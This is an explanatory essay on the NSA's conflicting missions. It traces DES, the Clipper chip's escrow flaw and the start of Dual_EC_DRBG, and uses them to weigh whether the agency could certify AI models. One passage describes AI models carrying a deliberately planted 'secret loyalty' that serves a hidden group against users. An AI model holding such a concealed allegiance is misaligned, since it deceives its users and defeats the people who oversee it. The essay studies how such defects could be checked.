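# The NSA's offensive and defensive missions, and whether it can be trusted to certify AI models

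## The NSA's two missions and how they conflict

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the part of the US defence department that makes and breaks codes. Its offensive mission is signals intelligence, which means gathering intelligence by intercepting communications and breaking into foreign systems. Its defensive mission is information assurance, which means protecting one's own communications and computers from interception and intrusion. The agency now mostly calls this work cybersecurity.

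Both missions depend on knowing the weaknesses in ciphers and computers. Either side of the agency could use that knowledge, but often one use rules out the other. If the NSA tells a manufacturer about a flaw, foreign targets receive the repair too, but if it keeps quiet, American users stay exposed. Its handling of that choice since the 1970s is the best public evidence of how far to rely on its technical assurances. That evidence is now relevant to AI models, because the government could one day ask the AI Security Center, which the NSA set up in 2023, to vouch for them.

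### How one agency came to hold both

Before 1949 the American army and navy each did their own codebreaking and secured their own messages. Howe's *The Early History of NSA* traces the merger to the Secretary of Defense's wish to cut spending. In May 1949 he ordered the Joint Chiefs of Staff to create a single agency for the armed forces, soon named the Armed Forces Security Agency. The chiefs gave it both jobs for economy and efficiency. But the people who protected American communications worked on Nebraska Avenue in Washington, while the codebreakers worked across the river at Arlington Hall in Virginia.

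President Truman replaced that agency with the NSA in 1952. According to the NSA's *Truman Memorandum* page, his memorandum of 24 October made the new organisation responsible for communications intelligence. The defensive role took longer to settle. A separate directive of the same day declared the security of federal communications a national responsibility and left a committee to decide who should do what. In the meantime, the NSA continued its predecessor's protective work.

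The committee's answer came a year later, in the National Security Council's *Communications Security (COMSEC)* (1953). The NSA's director would approve or prescribe the cipher methods in every department's equipment, analyse how well the government's own traffic resisted study, and produce the secret material that cipher machines need. The other departments evidently wanted the NSA's ciphers without giving it free access to their files. A department head could refuse to show the director the contents of any message, and the director had no vote on appeals against his own decisions. The arrangement began as a one-year trial, and according to Howe, the council replaced it with a more lasting one in 1957.

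### The rules that assign each mission

The NSA's offensive mission today comes mainly from *Executive Order 12333*, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and President George W. Bush amended in 2008. The order makes the NSA director responsible for both missions. The first duty it lists for the director is to collect and distribute signals intelligence, which no other department may do unless the Secretary of Defense delegates the work. The sixth is to act as National Manager for National Security Systems, the government systems that handle classified, military or intelligence work.

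National Security Directive 42 already gave the NSA's director the title of National Manager in July 1990, according to NIETP's *National Authority* (an archived page of an NSA training programme). President Trump rescinded that directive in June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), though older accounts of the agency still cite the 1990 directive as the basis of the defensive mission.

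Under the new memorandum, the director remains National Manager, approves the cryptography in National Security Systems and can issue emergency directives to the agencies that run them. The director must also operate a technical centre to "evaluate and certify" the security of those systems, so the NSA already does certification work, but only for those systems. Under its closing provisions, the memorandum may not be read as giving anyone power to interfere with the means of collecting intelligence, and no measure taken under it may impede the intelligence agencies' activities. Clauses that preserve existing powers are common in presidential orders, and this one may do little more than keep security rules from hampering spies' own equipment. But it gives no support to an official who wants to put defence first in a dispute.

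Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987 partly because some members thought the Reagan administration was taking over Congress's role. The act made the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, responsible for security standards, including encryption standards, for federal computers not used for national security. NIST was to draw on the NSA for technical advice and assistance.

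A memorandum that the NSA and NIST signed in 1989 determined how much control the NSA gained through that advice. The cybersecurity scholars Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, judge that it gave the NSA more influence than Congress seems to have intended. A working group of three people from each agency would settle technical questions, and either side could take a dispute up to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, where the defence department was very likely to win. The NSA also had the cryptographers, while NIST's computer security division was short of money for decades. The memorandum named the NSA's deputy director for information security as the group's contact, which suggests a defensive role, but the NSA gave the role to someone from signals intelligence. The technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, did not become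 co-chair until 1997. The NSA's members repeatedly overrode NIST's, including on the digital signature standard, and few people outside the group knew about these disputes.

The U.S. Code still requires NIST to consult other agencies, including the NSA, when it develops security standards. Another section reserves at least one seat for the NSA on the board that reviews NIST's proposals.

### Why the conflict grew

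The two missions conflicted much less in the agency's first few decades than they did later. Soviet forces and ministries used Soviet equipment on Soviet lines, and the American government used its own, so breaking Soviet systems and protecting American ones were separate engineering problems. A weakness in a Soviet cipher machine did not imply one in American equipment, and the NSA could exploit it for years without making anyone at home less secure.

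That separation has mostly disappeared. In August 2013, after the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked a large store of NSA documents, President Obama appointed a five-member Review Group to examine American surveillance. The group's final report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013), observed that soldiers, terrorists and ordinary citizens now use the same phones, laptops, operating systems and encryption. If American forces can exploit a weakness on a battlefield, somebody else can exploit it in Ohio. The armed forces also buy commercial hardware and software and rely on privately owned infrastructure.

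Encryption standards have spread in the same way. NIST's standards bind only civilian federal agencies, but companies in the United States and abroad build them into their products. Under the 2026 memorandum, National Security Systems must also meet or exceed them unless the committee that governs those systems decides otherwise. The political scientist Farrell points out in *The NSA is massively reorganizing itself. That's going to hurt its credibility* that the better the NSA does at helping create a strong standard, the harder it becomes for the agency to enter foreign networks that adopt it. If the agency promotes a weak standard, both foreign and American networks become easier to enter.

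The Review Group concluded that defenders usually cannot spread an effective fix without also revealing the vulnerability. When a flaw affected only military equipment, commanders could order their own people to fix it and tell nobody else. Civilian systems have many owners who are under no common command, and any message that reaches all of them will also reach adversaries. The old compromise, in which the offence keeps its access while the defence quietly protects its own side, therefore fails for most of the people who need protecting.

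### A flaw in a router

Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in a popular router, a device that directs traffic between computer networks. The flaw lets anyone take control of the router by sending it a certain malformed message. A foreign ministry and several hundred American hospitals use the router.

Keeping the flaw secret helps the offensive mission. Until someone repairs it, the agency's operators can copy any unencrypted traffic that passes through the ministry's router and try to reach the computers behind it. If the agency disclosed the flaw, they would probably lose more than this one source. Once the manufacturer issues a patch (a software repair), the ministry's technicians may wonder whether someone has already used the flaw and start looking for traces, and any other operation that relies on it could end at any time. Even if the agency stays silent, its operators could lose their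 access any day if an independent researcher reports the same flaw.

Silence hurts the defensive mission because it leaves the hospitals open to any criminal gang or foreign service that finds the same flaw, and gives them no reason to look for an intruder. An attacker who controls the router could disrupt the hospital's network or use it to reach patient records. Silence helps the defenders only by delaying the risk that comes with a patch. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old software with the new, so hospitals that are slow to install the patch run a higher risk for some weeks. They are safer than before once they install it, while silence leaves them in danger indefinitely.

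A middle course shows how narrow the formal defensive mission is. If some military networks used the same router, the National Manager could order their operators over a classified channel to change a setting that blocks the attack, without alerting the manufacturer. The agency could then correctly claim to have protected the systems in its charge, but the hospitals would still be vulnerable. The 2026 memorandum allows the NSA to work with private industry, but the agency can issue orders only for National Security Systems.

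Officials use the word "equities" for the competing interests at stake when a flaw could either be fixed for defence or kept for spying. Much of the argument over equities depends on guessing how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and how soon. Inside the NSA, the optimistic view, that only the NSA could exploit a given weakness and so leaving it open is safe, is called NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". An attack that needs an enormous computer might be beyond everyone else for a time, but the router flaw is a poor candidate for NOBUS because anyone can buy the router and take it apart.

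The analyst in this example found an accidental flaw. A backdoor is a hidden way to defeat a system's security that someone has put there deliberately. Kostyuk and Landau compare it to a key under a doormat, which lets in anyone who knows it is there. Backdoors fit the NOBUS idea better than ordinary flaws do, since a designer can build one that opens only with a secret number. The safety of everyone who uses the product then depends on that number staying secret and on nobody altering the backdoor. If the NSA plants a backdoor, it has to answer for creating the danger, not just for keeping quiet about somebody else's mistake.

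### The case for one agency, and the case against

The usual defence of combining the two missions is that attackers make good defenders, because people who break into systems know which protections hold up. Spying also yields warnings, and under the 2026 memorandum the director can issue an emergency directive based on intelligence about what an adversary intends to attack. Even Clarke and colleagues, who wanted to remove the Information Assurance Directorate from the NSA, accepted that experts learn from doing both kinds of work.

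The group objected to the incentives. Staff who have found a way into a system may not want a patch that shuts them out. Offensive success is also more visible inside a bureaucracy, because a new source of intelligence produces reports that senior managers read, while little happens in a good year for defence. The group added that the NSA needs the cooperation of companies and academics who own or understand most of what needs defending, and that many of the experts it met did not believe the agency was committed to its defensive mission. Those conversations took place within months of the Snowden leaks, when distrust was unusually high, so they are weak evidence about opinion at other times, although the point about incentives does not depend on them.

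The argument from skill is a good reason to let attackers and defenders exchange staff and findings, but not to let one director settle their disputes in private. The Review Group thought the two sides could make these exchanges from separate agencies. Whoever found a flaw could still choose not to disclose it, but the defensive agency would have its own head, whose job would be to object to such secrecy.

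### Certificates, and what to ask of each case

A certificate is an examiner's formal statement that it has tested a product and found it free of a stated defect. Other people rely on the certificate instead of testing the product themselves, so they have to trust the examiner's competence and honesty. Few would question the NSA's competence in breaking codes, but its honesty is harder to take for granted, because the agency may have a reason to keep a defect secret and could even have introduced it.

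The relevant defect in an AI model is a hidden allegiance, a concealed disposition to serve a particular person or group against the interests of the model's users. Research papers often call this a "secret loyalty". Like a backdoor, it is put there deliberately, and ordinary users can't easily see it. No known public document gives the NSA the job of certifying that models are free of hidden allegiances, so the value of such a certificate is a hypothetical question. The closest available guide is the agency's past conduct with ciphers and software.

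Three questions make the cases comparable. The first is what the NSA knew about the weakness at the time. An agency that missed a flaw, one that found it and one that planted it should be judged differently, even if users suffered the same harm. The second is which mission prevailed when the two conflicted. The agency's actions are better evidence of this than its officials' stated values. The third is whether outsiders could use the design, the test results or the agency's reasons to check its work while there was still time to act on what they found.

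## The Data Encryption Standard: strengthened and shortened by the same agency

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher the American government adopted in the 1970s to protect its unclassified computer data. Manufacturers also built it into equipment for private industry, and some foreign governments used it. IBM designed DES, and the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), renamed NIST in 1988, issued it. The NSA reviewed the design before NBS approved it. During the review, the NSA helped strengthen the cipher's inner workings but also pressed IBM to shorten the key.

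### From a bank's cash machines to a federal standard

IBM had a cipher, called Lucifer, before the government asked for one. In 1971 Lloyds Bank in London wanted to secure the messages of its cash machines, and the IBM researcher Horst Feistel supplied the design. IBM then formed a group under Walter Tuchman to develop encryption for banking. The fullest inside account of what followed is in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), a top-secret NSA history that became public years later.

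NBS first invited proposals for a standard cipher in May 1973. It had no cryptographer on staff, as Kostyuk and Landau point out, so it relied on the NSA to judge the entries. The first entries were disappointing, and the NSA began work on a cipher of its own. Then Howard Rosenblum, an NSA deputy director, discovered that Tuchman was adapting Lucifer for general use. The NSA gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked with him on the design.

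According to NIST's short history, *Data Encryption Standard*, NBS repeated its invitation in August 1974, received IBM's cipher and published the specification in March 1975. Sources date the adoption differently, partly because it took several steps. NBS adopted DES in November 1976 (NIST's history has November 1977, which looks like a mistake), published it as a standard in January 1977 and made it official that July.

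People inside the NSA disagreed about whether to help. Johnson writes that the offensive side worried a good commercial cipher would spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was stealing information on a large scale from the telephone calls of the American government and its defence contractors. The defensive argument won, and the NSA agreed to help.

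The agency then looked for ways to limit the damage to its spying. A single dominant standard might drive out competing ciphers and leave its codebreakers fewer to break. The NSA also considered whether the cipher could be weak enough for someone with very expensive equipment to break by trying huge numbers of keys, but strong enough to withstand any other attack. It helped IBM strengthen the design against those other attacks, while trying to persuade the company to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56 bits. The sentences in Johnson's history that describe this were blacked out in an earlier public release, and a government appeals panel later restored them.

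### What eight bits were worth

A key is a secret number that controls how a cipher scrambles a message. Computers store it as a string of bits (0s and 1s). An attacker who has an encrypted message and knows part of the original can try one key after another until one decrypts the message to text that matches the known part. No cipher with a fixed-length key can rule out this brute-force attack, so the only protection is to have too many possible keys to try. Each bit in the key doubles that number, so shortening the key by one bit halves the search.

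The times below assume an attacker who tries 92 billion keys a second, a speed that a purpose-built machine reached in 1998. On average, an attacker finds the key after trying about half the possible keys.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 51 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.4 years |

The 56-bit compromise made a search of every possible key 256 times shorter than it would have been with 64 bits. The NSA's preferred length of 48 bits would have made it 65,536 times shorter. DES keys still take up 64 bits, but the cipher uses only 56 of them, and the other eight are for detecting errors.

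Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, cryptographers at Stanford University, argued from the start that 56 bits were too few. In *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977), they sketched a machine with a million chips, each testing one key every microsecond, that would try every key in about 20 hours. They estimated that it would cost $20 million, or about $5,000 for each key found if it ran for five years, and they expected the cost of computing to keep falling tenfold every five years.

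The National Bureau of Standards had already made the design of such a machine the test problem for a workshop in August 1976. Its officials said that a search on their existing computers would take 17,000 years, but critics were talking about special-purpose hardware. Johnson reports that leading academics thought about $9 million would be enough to build it, while another estimate at the workshop was $72 million for a machine that might be ready by 1990.

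At a second workshop that September, one participant suggested that a machine to break DES would cost $200 million and predicted that nobody would ever build it. A superpower could afford even that, so the estimates mattered mainly for judging when criminals and companies could afford an attack. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records the meeting's conclusion that 56 bits were adequate "at present" for business use, but that 48 bits, the length the NSA had wanted, were too short for most purposes.

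In 1997 thousands of computers linked over the internet found a DES key in 96 days. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, then worked with two companies to build a key-search machine for less than $250,000. According to the *DES Key Search Project* page, the machine had more than 37,000 search units and found its first key on 15 July 1998, after 56 hours. At its stated speed, it had by then tried about a quarter of the possible keys.

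The machine was roughly a tenth as fast as the one Diffie and Hellman had proposed, and cost about an eightieth as much. They had either expected costs to fall faster or set their first estimate too low, but they were right about the weakness. A government with a hundred times the foundation's budget could have exploited it years earlier.

The key's short length was public and an attacker needed no secret to exploit it, so it was not a backdoor. For a while it fitted the idea of NOBUS better, because in the 1970s few organisations besides the NSA could have paid for the search. That advantage was bound to disappear as chips became cheaper.

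### The substitution tables

DES encrypts text in blocks of 64 bits and scrambles each block in sixteen rounds. In every round it combines half of the block with 48 bits of the key, runs the result through eight substitution tables and uses the output to change the other half. Each table, which cryptographers call an S-box, replaces six bits with four. The rest of the cipher is linear, so without the tables an attacker could write the cipher as a set of simple equations and solve them for the key. A hidden weakness in the tables could therefore ruin the whole cipher.

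Differential cryptanalysis is an attack that compares two encrypted messages. It exploits the way DES combines text with the key, an operation called exclusive-or, which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. Suppose one message contains the bits 1100 and another has 1010 in the same place. They differ in the middle two positions, so their difference is 0110. If the key bits are 0111, the messages become 1011 and 1101, and the difference between those is still 0110. An attacker who doesn't know the key therefore still knows what difference enters the tables.

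The tables change the difference unevenly. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example from the first table, in which 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs with a certain difference produce the same output difference. An attacker who guesses that output difference will be right a quarter of the time. By chaining such guesses from round to round, the attacker can predict the difference between the two encrypted messages. If a pair matches the prediction, the guesses were probably right, and the attacker can start working out bits of the key.

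Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, describes how they defended DES against this attack. They allowed no output difference for more than 8 of the 32 pairs. They also chose the tables and the connections between them so that a difference in one table would quickly spread to others, which forces the attacker to make more bets. The best remaining pattern works about once in 234 attempts for every two rounds. It has to hold for twelve rounds, so the chance of success is 1/234 to the sixth power, or about one in 160 trillion.

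The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who developed the attack independently in the late 1980s, calculated that it needed the same number of messages. The attacker would have to choose all 160 trillion messages, more than a million gigabytes of text, and get the victim's own machine to encrypt them. That is fewer operations than trying 72 quadrillion keys, but brute force remained the practical way to break DES because an attacker can try keys on private equipment without the victim's help.

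Who deserves credit for the tables is less clear. Coppersmith says that IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". He describes the NSA's part as technical advice. IBM's designer told the September 1976 workshop that the company had derived its design rules independently and that some happened to match classified ones. Johnson gives the NSA a larger role and writes that it worked closely with IBM to strengthen the tables. Each man had some reason to favour his employer.

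If IBM's version is right, DES would probably have had strong tables without the NSA, and the agency's main effect on the cipher was to shorten the key. If Johnson's is right, the NSA also used some of its secret knowledge to protect the public. In both versions, the agency apparently already understood the attack and passed up an opportunity to leave DES vulnerable to it.

In the early 1990s the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, a related attack that needs less text. Coppersmith acknowledged that the tables would have resisted it better under a stricter design rule, and he did not recall the team using one. Either the NSA had not discovered this attack in the 1970s or it did not pass on the defence. Coppersmith still considered linear cryptanalysis much harder to carry out than a search through the keys.

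### What outsiders could and could not check

NBS had published every step of DES and every number in its tables, but not the reasons for choosing those numbers. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules secret, because publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis to other countries. This secrecy looked suspicious to outsiders. Hellman later told Communications of the ACM that DES had come "full-blown from the brow of Zeus", where Zeus was NBS, the NSA, IBM "or some combination".

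One participant at the September workshop had found patterns in the tables. He could not identify a weakness, but he thought the patterns resembled structure that might hide a trapdoor, an older word for a backdoor. IBM's designer replied that nobody had built one in, and that 17 person-years of analysis had found no shortcut. Branstad and colleagues record that most of those present accepted his explanation. Some suggested combining three independently chosen sets of tables, from NBS, IBM and the engineers' professional body, the IEEE, so that none of the three could control the result. The final standard kept IBM's tables.

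Senate staff then investigated with access to secret material. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), the NSA had not tampered with the design but had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", a milder description than Johnson's account of the bargaining. Most of the scientists the staff consulted thought DES would be more than adequate for at least five to ten years, and the NSA had recommended it to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds. The full study was classified, so the public could not check the committee's conclusions against it.

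The NSA had also certified that, to the best of its knowledge, DES was free of "any statistical or mathematical weaknesses". No later evidence shows that this was dishonest, and it may well have been true. But a short key doesn't count as a weakness of that kind, so the certification didn't cover the one weakness that the agency had negotiated. It would have misled anyone who took it as a judgment on the overall strength of DES.

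Independent researchers could check such statements instead of trusting them, but the NSA was looking for ways to restrict their work. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the IEEE that authors might need government approval to publish papers on cryptography. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that he had acted on his own. Johnson agrees, but adds that the agency was considering the same legal argument internally. The NSA's lawyers later drafted a bill that would have let a government board restrict sensitive research for up to five years. The bill made no progress in Congress.

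Open research cleared the tables of suspicion. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES in 1989, and publications from 1990 onwards explained the method. Coppersmith then published IBM's design rules in 1994, nineteen years after NBS had published the cipher. For most of that time, critics could not tell whether the odd patterns in the tables were protection or sabotage, since either would have given the agency a reason to ask for secrecy. They also objected to the short key, and were right about that. The key's length was public, but the suspected trapdoor drew attention to the tables, which were sound.

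Because users could see that the key was short, they could also compensate for it. Some encrypted each message three times with two different keys, which put a brute-force search far out of reach, but many others had no such protection. In his foreword to *Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) predicted that people would keep using the cipher for decades because they had invested so much in equipment that relied on it.

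NIST chose the successor to DES more openly. In 1997 it invited proposals for a cipher with keys of 128 bits or more, and cryptographers from around the world published their attacks on the fifteen entries. The winner, designed by two Belgian researchers, became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. The NSA's own designs have continued to meet distrust, including Speck, a cipher it published decades after DES.

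## The Clipper chip: a secret cipher reviewed by invited experts

In 1993 the NSA offered the American public a much stronger cipher than DES, but this time it kept the whole design secret. The cipher came inside the Clipper chip, a microchip for telephones that also let the government decrypt calls if it had legal authority. In this arrangement, called key escrow, custodians keep a copy of each key and release it only under set conditions. The government disclosed this access, unlike the backdoor in the later standard Dual_EC_DRBG. Since the public could not examine the cipher, the government invited outside experts to do so and publish their findings, and five accepted.

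### The government's case

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. According to Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, officials feared that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it (*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, 2011). Sessions (1993), then director of the FBI, told the White House that the NSA had developed Clipper at the Justice Department's request. He proposed buying 9,000 of the devices for about $9 million.

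The Clinton administration announced the plan in April 1993. The White House directive *Public Encryption Management* (1993) argued that cheap, strong encryption could make lawful wiretaps useless. For example, a judge might approve a wiretap on a drug smuggler, but the police would record only noise. Clipper gave investigators no new legal powers, since they would still need the same authorisation as before. Nobody had to buy it, and the directive promised that investigators' access "will not be concealed from the American public".

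This was a serious case because most people's calls had no encryption, so a Clipper telephone would have protected them from thieves and foreign spies without making them any easier for the police to tap. But the plan served intelligence as well as police work. The directive warned that exported encryption could thwart American spying, and companies already needed a licence to export it.

The obvious objection was that criminals would buy something else. Officials could reply that many criminals use whatever telephone is available, but that argument works only if Clipper becomes the usual choice. Critics suspected that the government would go on to ban rival products. They had some grounds for this, because a classified 1992 FBI report had argued for prohibiting encryption that the police could not decrypt, as Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* recounts. The administration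 said it would not propose such a law.

### How the chip gave access

Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, scrambles text in 64-bit blocks over 32 rounds. Its 80-bit key is 24 bits longer than the DES key, so there are about 16.8 million times as many possible keys. The machine that could try every DES key in nine days would have needed more than 400,000 years to try every Skipjack key.

Two telephones set up a new session key for each call. Each chip also held its own permanent unit key and a family key that it shared with other chips. The government split every unit key into two parts and gave each part to a different custodian. The unit key could be recovered by combining the parts with exclusive-or, the operation DES uses to combine text with its key. If the parts began 0110 and 1100, for example, the key began 1010. A custodian could learn nothing about the unit key from one part alone, because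 any key was still possible depending on the other part.

At the start of a call, the chip sent a three-part, 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field encrypted with the family key.

| Part | Length | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number of the chip | 32 bits | Shows investigators which unit key to request |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Unlocks the call |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip test whether the field is valid |

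An investigator would record the call, decrypt the field with the family key and read the serial number. The two custodians would check the investigator's legal authority and supply their parts of the unit key. The investigator could then decrypt the session key and use it to decrypt the call.

A unit key could decrypt all of its chip's past and future calls, so a custodian's mistake could expose far more than a court had approved. NIST acknowledged in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that the first chip had no technical safeguard against this and that protection depended on office procedures.

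A chip would decrypt a call only after receiving a field with a valid checksum, a rule meant to stop people from leaving the field out. Skipjack had to stay secret for the same reason, because anyone who knew the cipher could have built a compatible telephone that ignored the field. This secrecy, which also kept outside cryptographers from testing Skipjack, protected the government's access and did not benefit callers.

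### What the five experts examined

NIST invited eleven experts, who would need security clearances, and six declined. The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of the technology company BBN, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES. Maher was working on AT&T's Clipper telephone at the time, so he had a stake in the outcome.

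The experts published their findings on 28 July 1993, 37 days after their first meeting, as *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). At that three-day meeting, Skipjack's designer explained every step of the cipher and the reason for each feature. The head of the NSA's evaluation team described how dozens of the agency's staff had tried to break it, many for at least a year. The ideas behind Skipjack were much older than the Clipper plan. The NSA made the initial design in 1987, from a family of ciphers that it used for classified messages.

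The reviewers did some work of their own before a second three-day meeting in July. Denning ran statistical tests on a supercomputer at the NSA. The agency's staff helped program them, and Martin Hellman, the critic of DES, offered suggestions. The tests found no pattern linking the encrypted text to the key or the original message. The reviewers also checked for certain weak keys and judged that differential cryptanalysis would be no faster than trying every key. Kent compared Skipjack with NSA ciphers he already knew.

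Brickell and his colleagues acknowledged that a full evaluation would have taken many person-years, so they concentrated on reviewing how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. Their verdict therefore depended heavily on the agency's account of its own work, although they had seen the complete design and could have noticed a crude flaw.

The reviewers concluded that there was no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking Skipjack, or break it within the next 30 to 40 years by trying every key. They also concluded that the cipher would be just as strong if its design became public.

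The first conclusion came from simple arithmetic. Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer than DES's, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to search. If the cost of computing halves every eighteen months, Skipjack will take 36 years (24 × 1.5) to become as cheap to break as DES was in 1993. The reviewers treated DES as a safe benchmark because nobody had demonstrated a way to break it, which looked complacent when the Electronic Frontier Foundation did so in 1998. The mistake mattered little for Skipjack, because by the same rule a machine that could break it as cheaply and quickly as the foundation's broke DES would not arrive until 2034.

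The report assessed only the cipher, although Brickell and colleagues wrote in it that the safety of calls depended on the whole system. NSA staff had briefed the reviewers on the access field, but engineers were still designing parts of the escrow arrangements. The reviewers therefore postponed their assessment of the access field, the custodians and the chip's resistance to tampering until a final report.

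NIST was less careful about this distinction in February 1994, when it announced that the Secretary of Commerce had approved the standard. Nineteen industry organisations and 213 individuals had complained that the government had not announced the details of the escrow system. NIST replied that independent experts had examined the classified algorithm, which was true, but the algorithm was only one component of the system.

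### Forty-two minutes

Blaze found the flaw using a prototype encryption card for computers that the NSA had given him, which contained a relative of the Clipper chip. He had no access to the secret design and experimented only through the card's ordinary connections. The agency helped its critics more than its reputation would suggest. Its staff also briefed Bell Laboratories on key escrow and agreed that Blaze could publish whatever he found.

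*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that the receiving chip could test only the checksum in the law enforcement access field. The chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not tell whether the field contained the session key. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string had a one in 65,536 chance of passing.

A cheating user could therefore feed random strings to his own card until it accepted one, then send that string with the message. The recipient's unmodified equipment would accept it too. An investigator who decrypted the string would find a meaningless serial number and a useless session key.

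Each attempt took about 38 milliseconds, and the search needed 65,536 attempts on average, or about 42 minutes. Sixty cards working together would have cut that to under 45 seconds. Blaze tried the method in a program for storing encrypted files, where users would barely notice the delay. It would also have suited email, but 42 minutes was too long to wait before a telephone call, which was Clipper's main purpose. Two people who both wanted to evade the system did not need to search. The receiver's device could generate a valid field and feed it back to itself, so the sender never had to transmit one.

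Callers who exploited the flaw were safer from wiretaps than the designers intended, and it didn't let anyone read a user's messages. It also didn't contradict the panel's verdict on Skipjack. If anything, a strong cipher made the flaw more serious for the government, because investigators who lost the access field could not break the encryption instead.

A longer checksum of 32 bits would have made the search impractical, because one card would have needed more than five years to run it. The 128-bit field had no spare room, but Blaze suggested making room by including only 64 bits of the session key and leaving investigators to find the other 16 by trial, which would have taken them a few seconds.

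Finding the weakness did not require a card. Blaze credits Ken Shirriff with raising the possibility in an internet newsgroup on 27 January 1994, thirteen days before the government published the approved standard. After the New York Times reported on Blaze's draft on its front page, NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* (June 1994) said that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could defeat the access feature. If so, they knew about a limitation that the public had not heard of. But NIST did not say which weakness they had known about, and an agency caught by surprise might have given the same answer.

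NIST also argued that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would choose an easier method, such as using a device without escrow or adding a second layer of encryption. This was a fair reply to Blaze, but with it NIST conceded the main objection to Clipper, that people could easily avoid the escrow system.

The expert review was honest and, as far as anyone knows, correct, but it gave no assurance about the escrow system, the feature that set Clipper apart from an ordinary encryption chip. Skipjack had been tested for years, while the escrow system was new and unfinished, so the reviewers reported first on the component least likely to fail. Anyone relying on a certificate needs to know which parts of a product the examiners tested and whether the untested parts could defeat its purpose.

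### Why the scheme failed

Few people bought the telephones, which cost more than $1,000 each. Blaze writes in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that the government was the only major customer. Most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years. Clipper required a special chip at a time when software could increasingly do the same job for almost nothing. Pretty Good Privacy, a free encryption program by Philip Zimmermann, had already spread around the world, and the government held no copy of its users' keys.

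Nearly all the industry organisations and individuals who commented on the draft standard opposed it. Most of their 298 comments came through a campaign by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, so the count is a poor measure of public opinion, but few companies publicly supported the plan. Walker (1994), testifying for industry, thought most Americans would accept key escrow if a law established it and the courts held the keys, but the administration had proposed neither.

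Jarvis and Martin interviewed people who had taken part in the dispute and concluded that the decisive argument was economic, with American technology companies persuading the government that key escrow would hold back their growth abroad. Only about a fifth of the 55 people they approached agreed to an interview, and participants tend to remember their own side's arguments as decisive. Still, the explanation fits what happened next. The government tried several revised versions of key escrow, gave up by the end of the decade and relaxed the export rules.

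The government's fears did not come true in the years that followed. Blaze cites the official wiretap report for 2010, in which investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases and it never prevented them from obtaining the evidence. Those figures omit wiretaps that police did not attempt because they expected encryption, and they predate strong encryption becoming standard on mobile phones. They are good evidence that the danger was not urgent in 1993, but they don't show whether lawful access is worth having now.

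### Skipjack in public

The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, after Clipper had failed commercially. Eli Biham, Adi Shamir and three colleagues circulated their first observations the next day, after several hours of work. They followed them within a week with *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998).

Their best-known result used a new form of differential cryptanalysis, which looks for differences that can never appear instead of ones that appear unusually often. The attacker can discard any trial key that would produce an impossible difference. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) showed that this could break a version of Skipjack with 31 of its 32 rounds about four times faster than trying every key. The attack does not work on the full cipher, and as of 2009 researchers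 knew of no other attack that did.

The panel's conclusion therefore held up, but public analysis showed that the cipher's security margin was narrow. Biham and colleagues also found that removing three of its 320 exclusive-or operations would let a personal computer break it in a few seconds. The NSA may have judged the design very precisely, or it may have come closer to failure than it realised. Users could not have learned of this margin from the 1993 report, and few people had any reason to care about it by the time outside cryptographers could measure it.

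## Dual_EC_DRBG: a backdoor in a federal standard

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator) is a method of producing random numbers for encryption. The NSA designed it, and NIST published it in a federal standard in 2006. Anyone who knows a certain secret number can predict its output. The government had told buyers of Clipper that it could decrypt their calls, but it gave no such notice about Dual_EC_DRBG. No public document proves that the NSA kept the secret number, but the evidence that it did is strong. In 2012 intruders used the same design against the customers of Juniper Networks, an American company.

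### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

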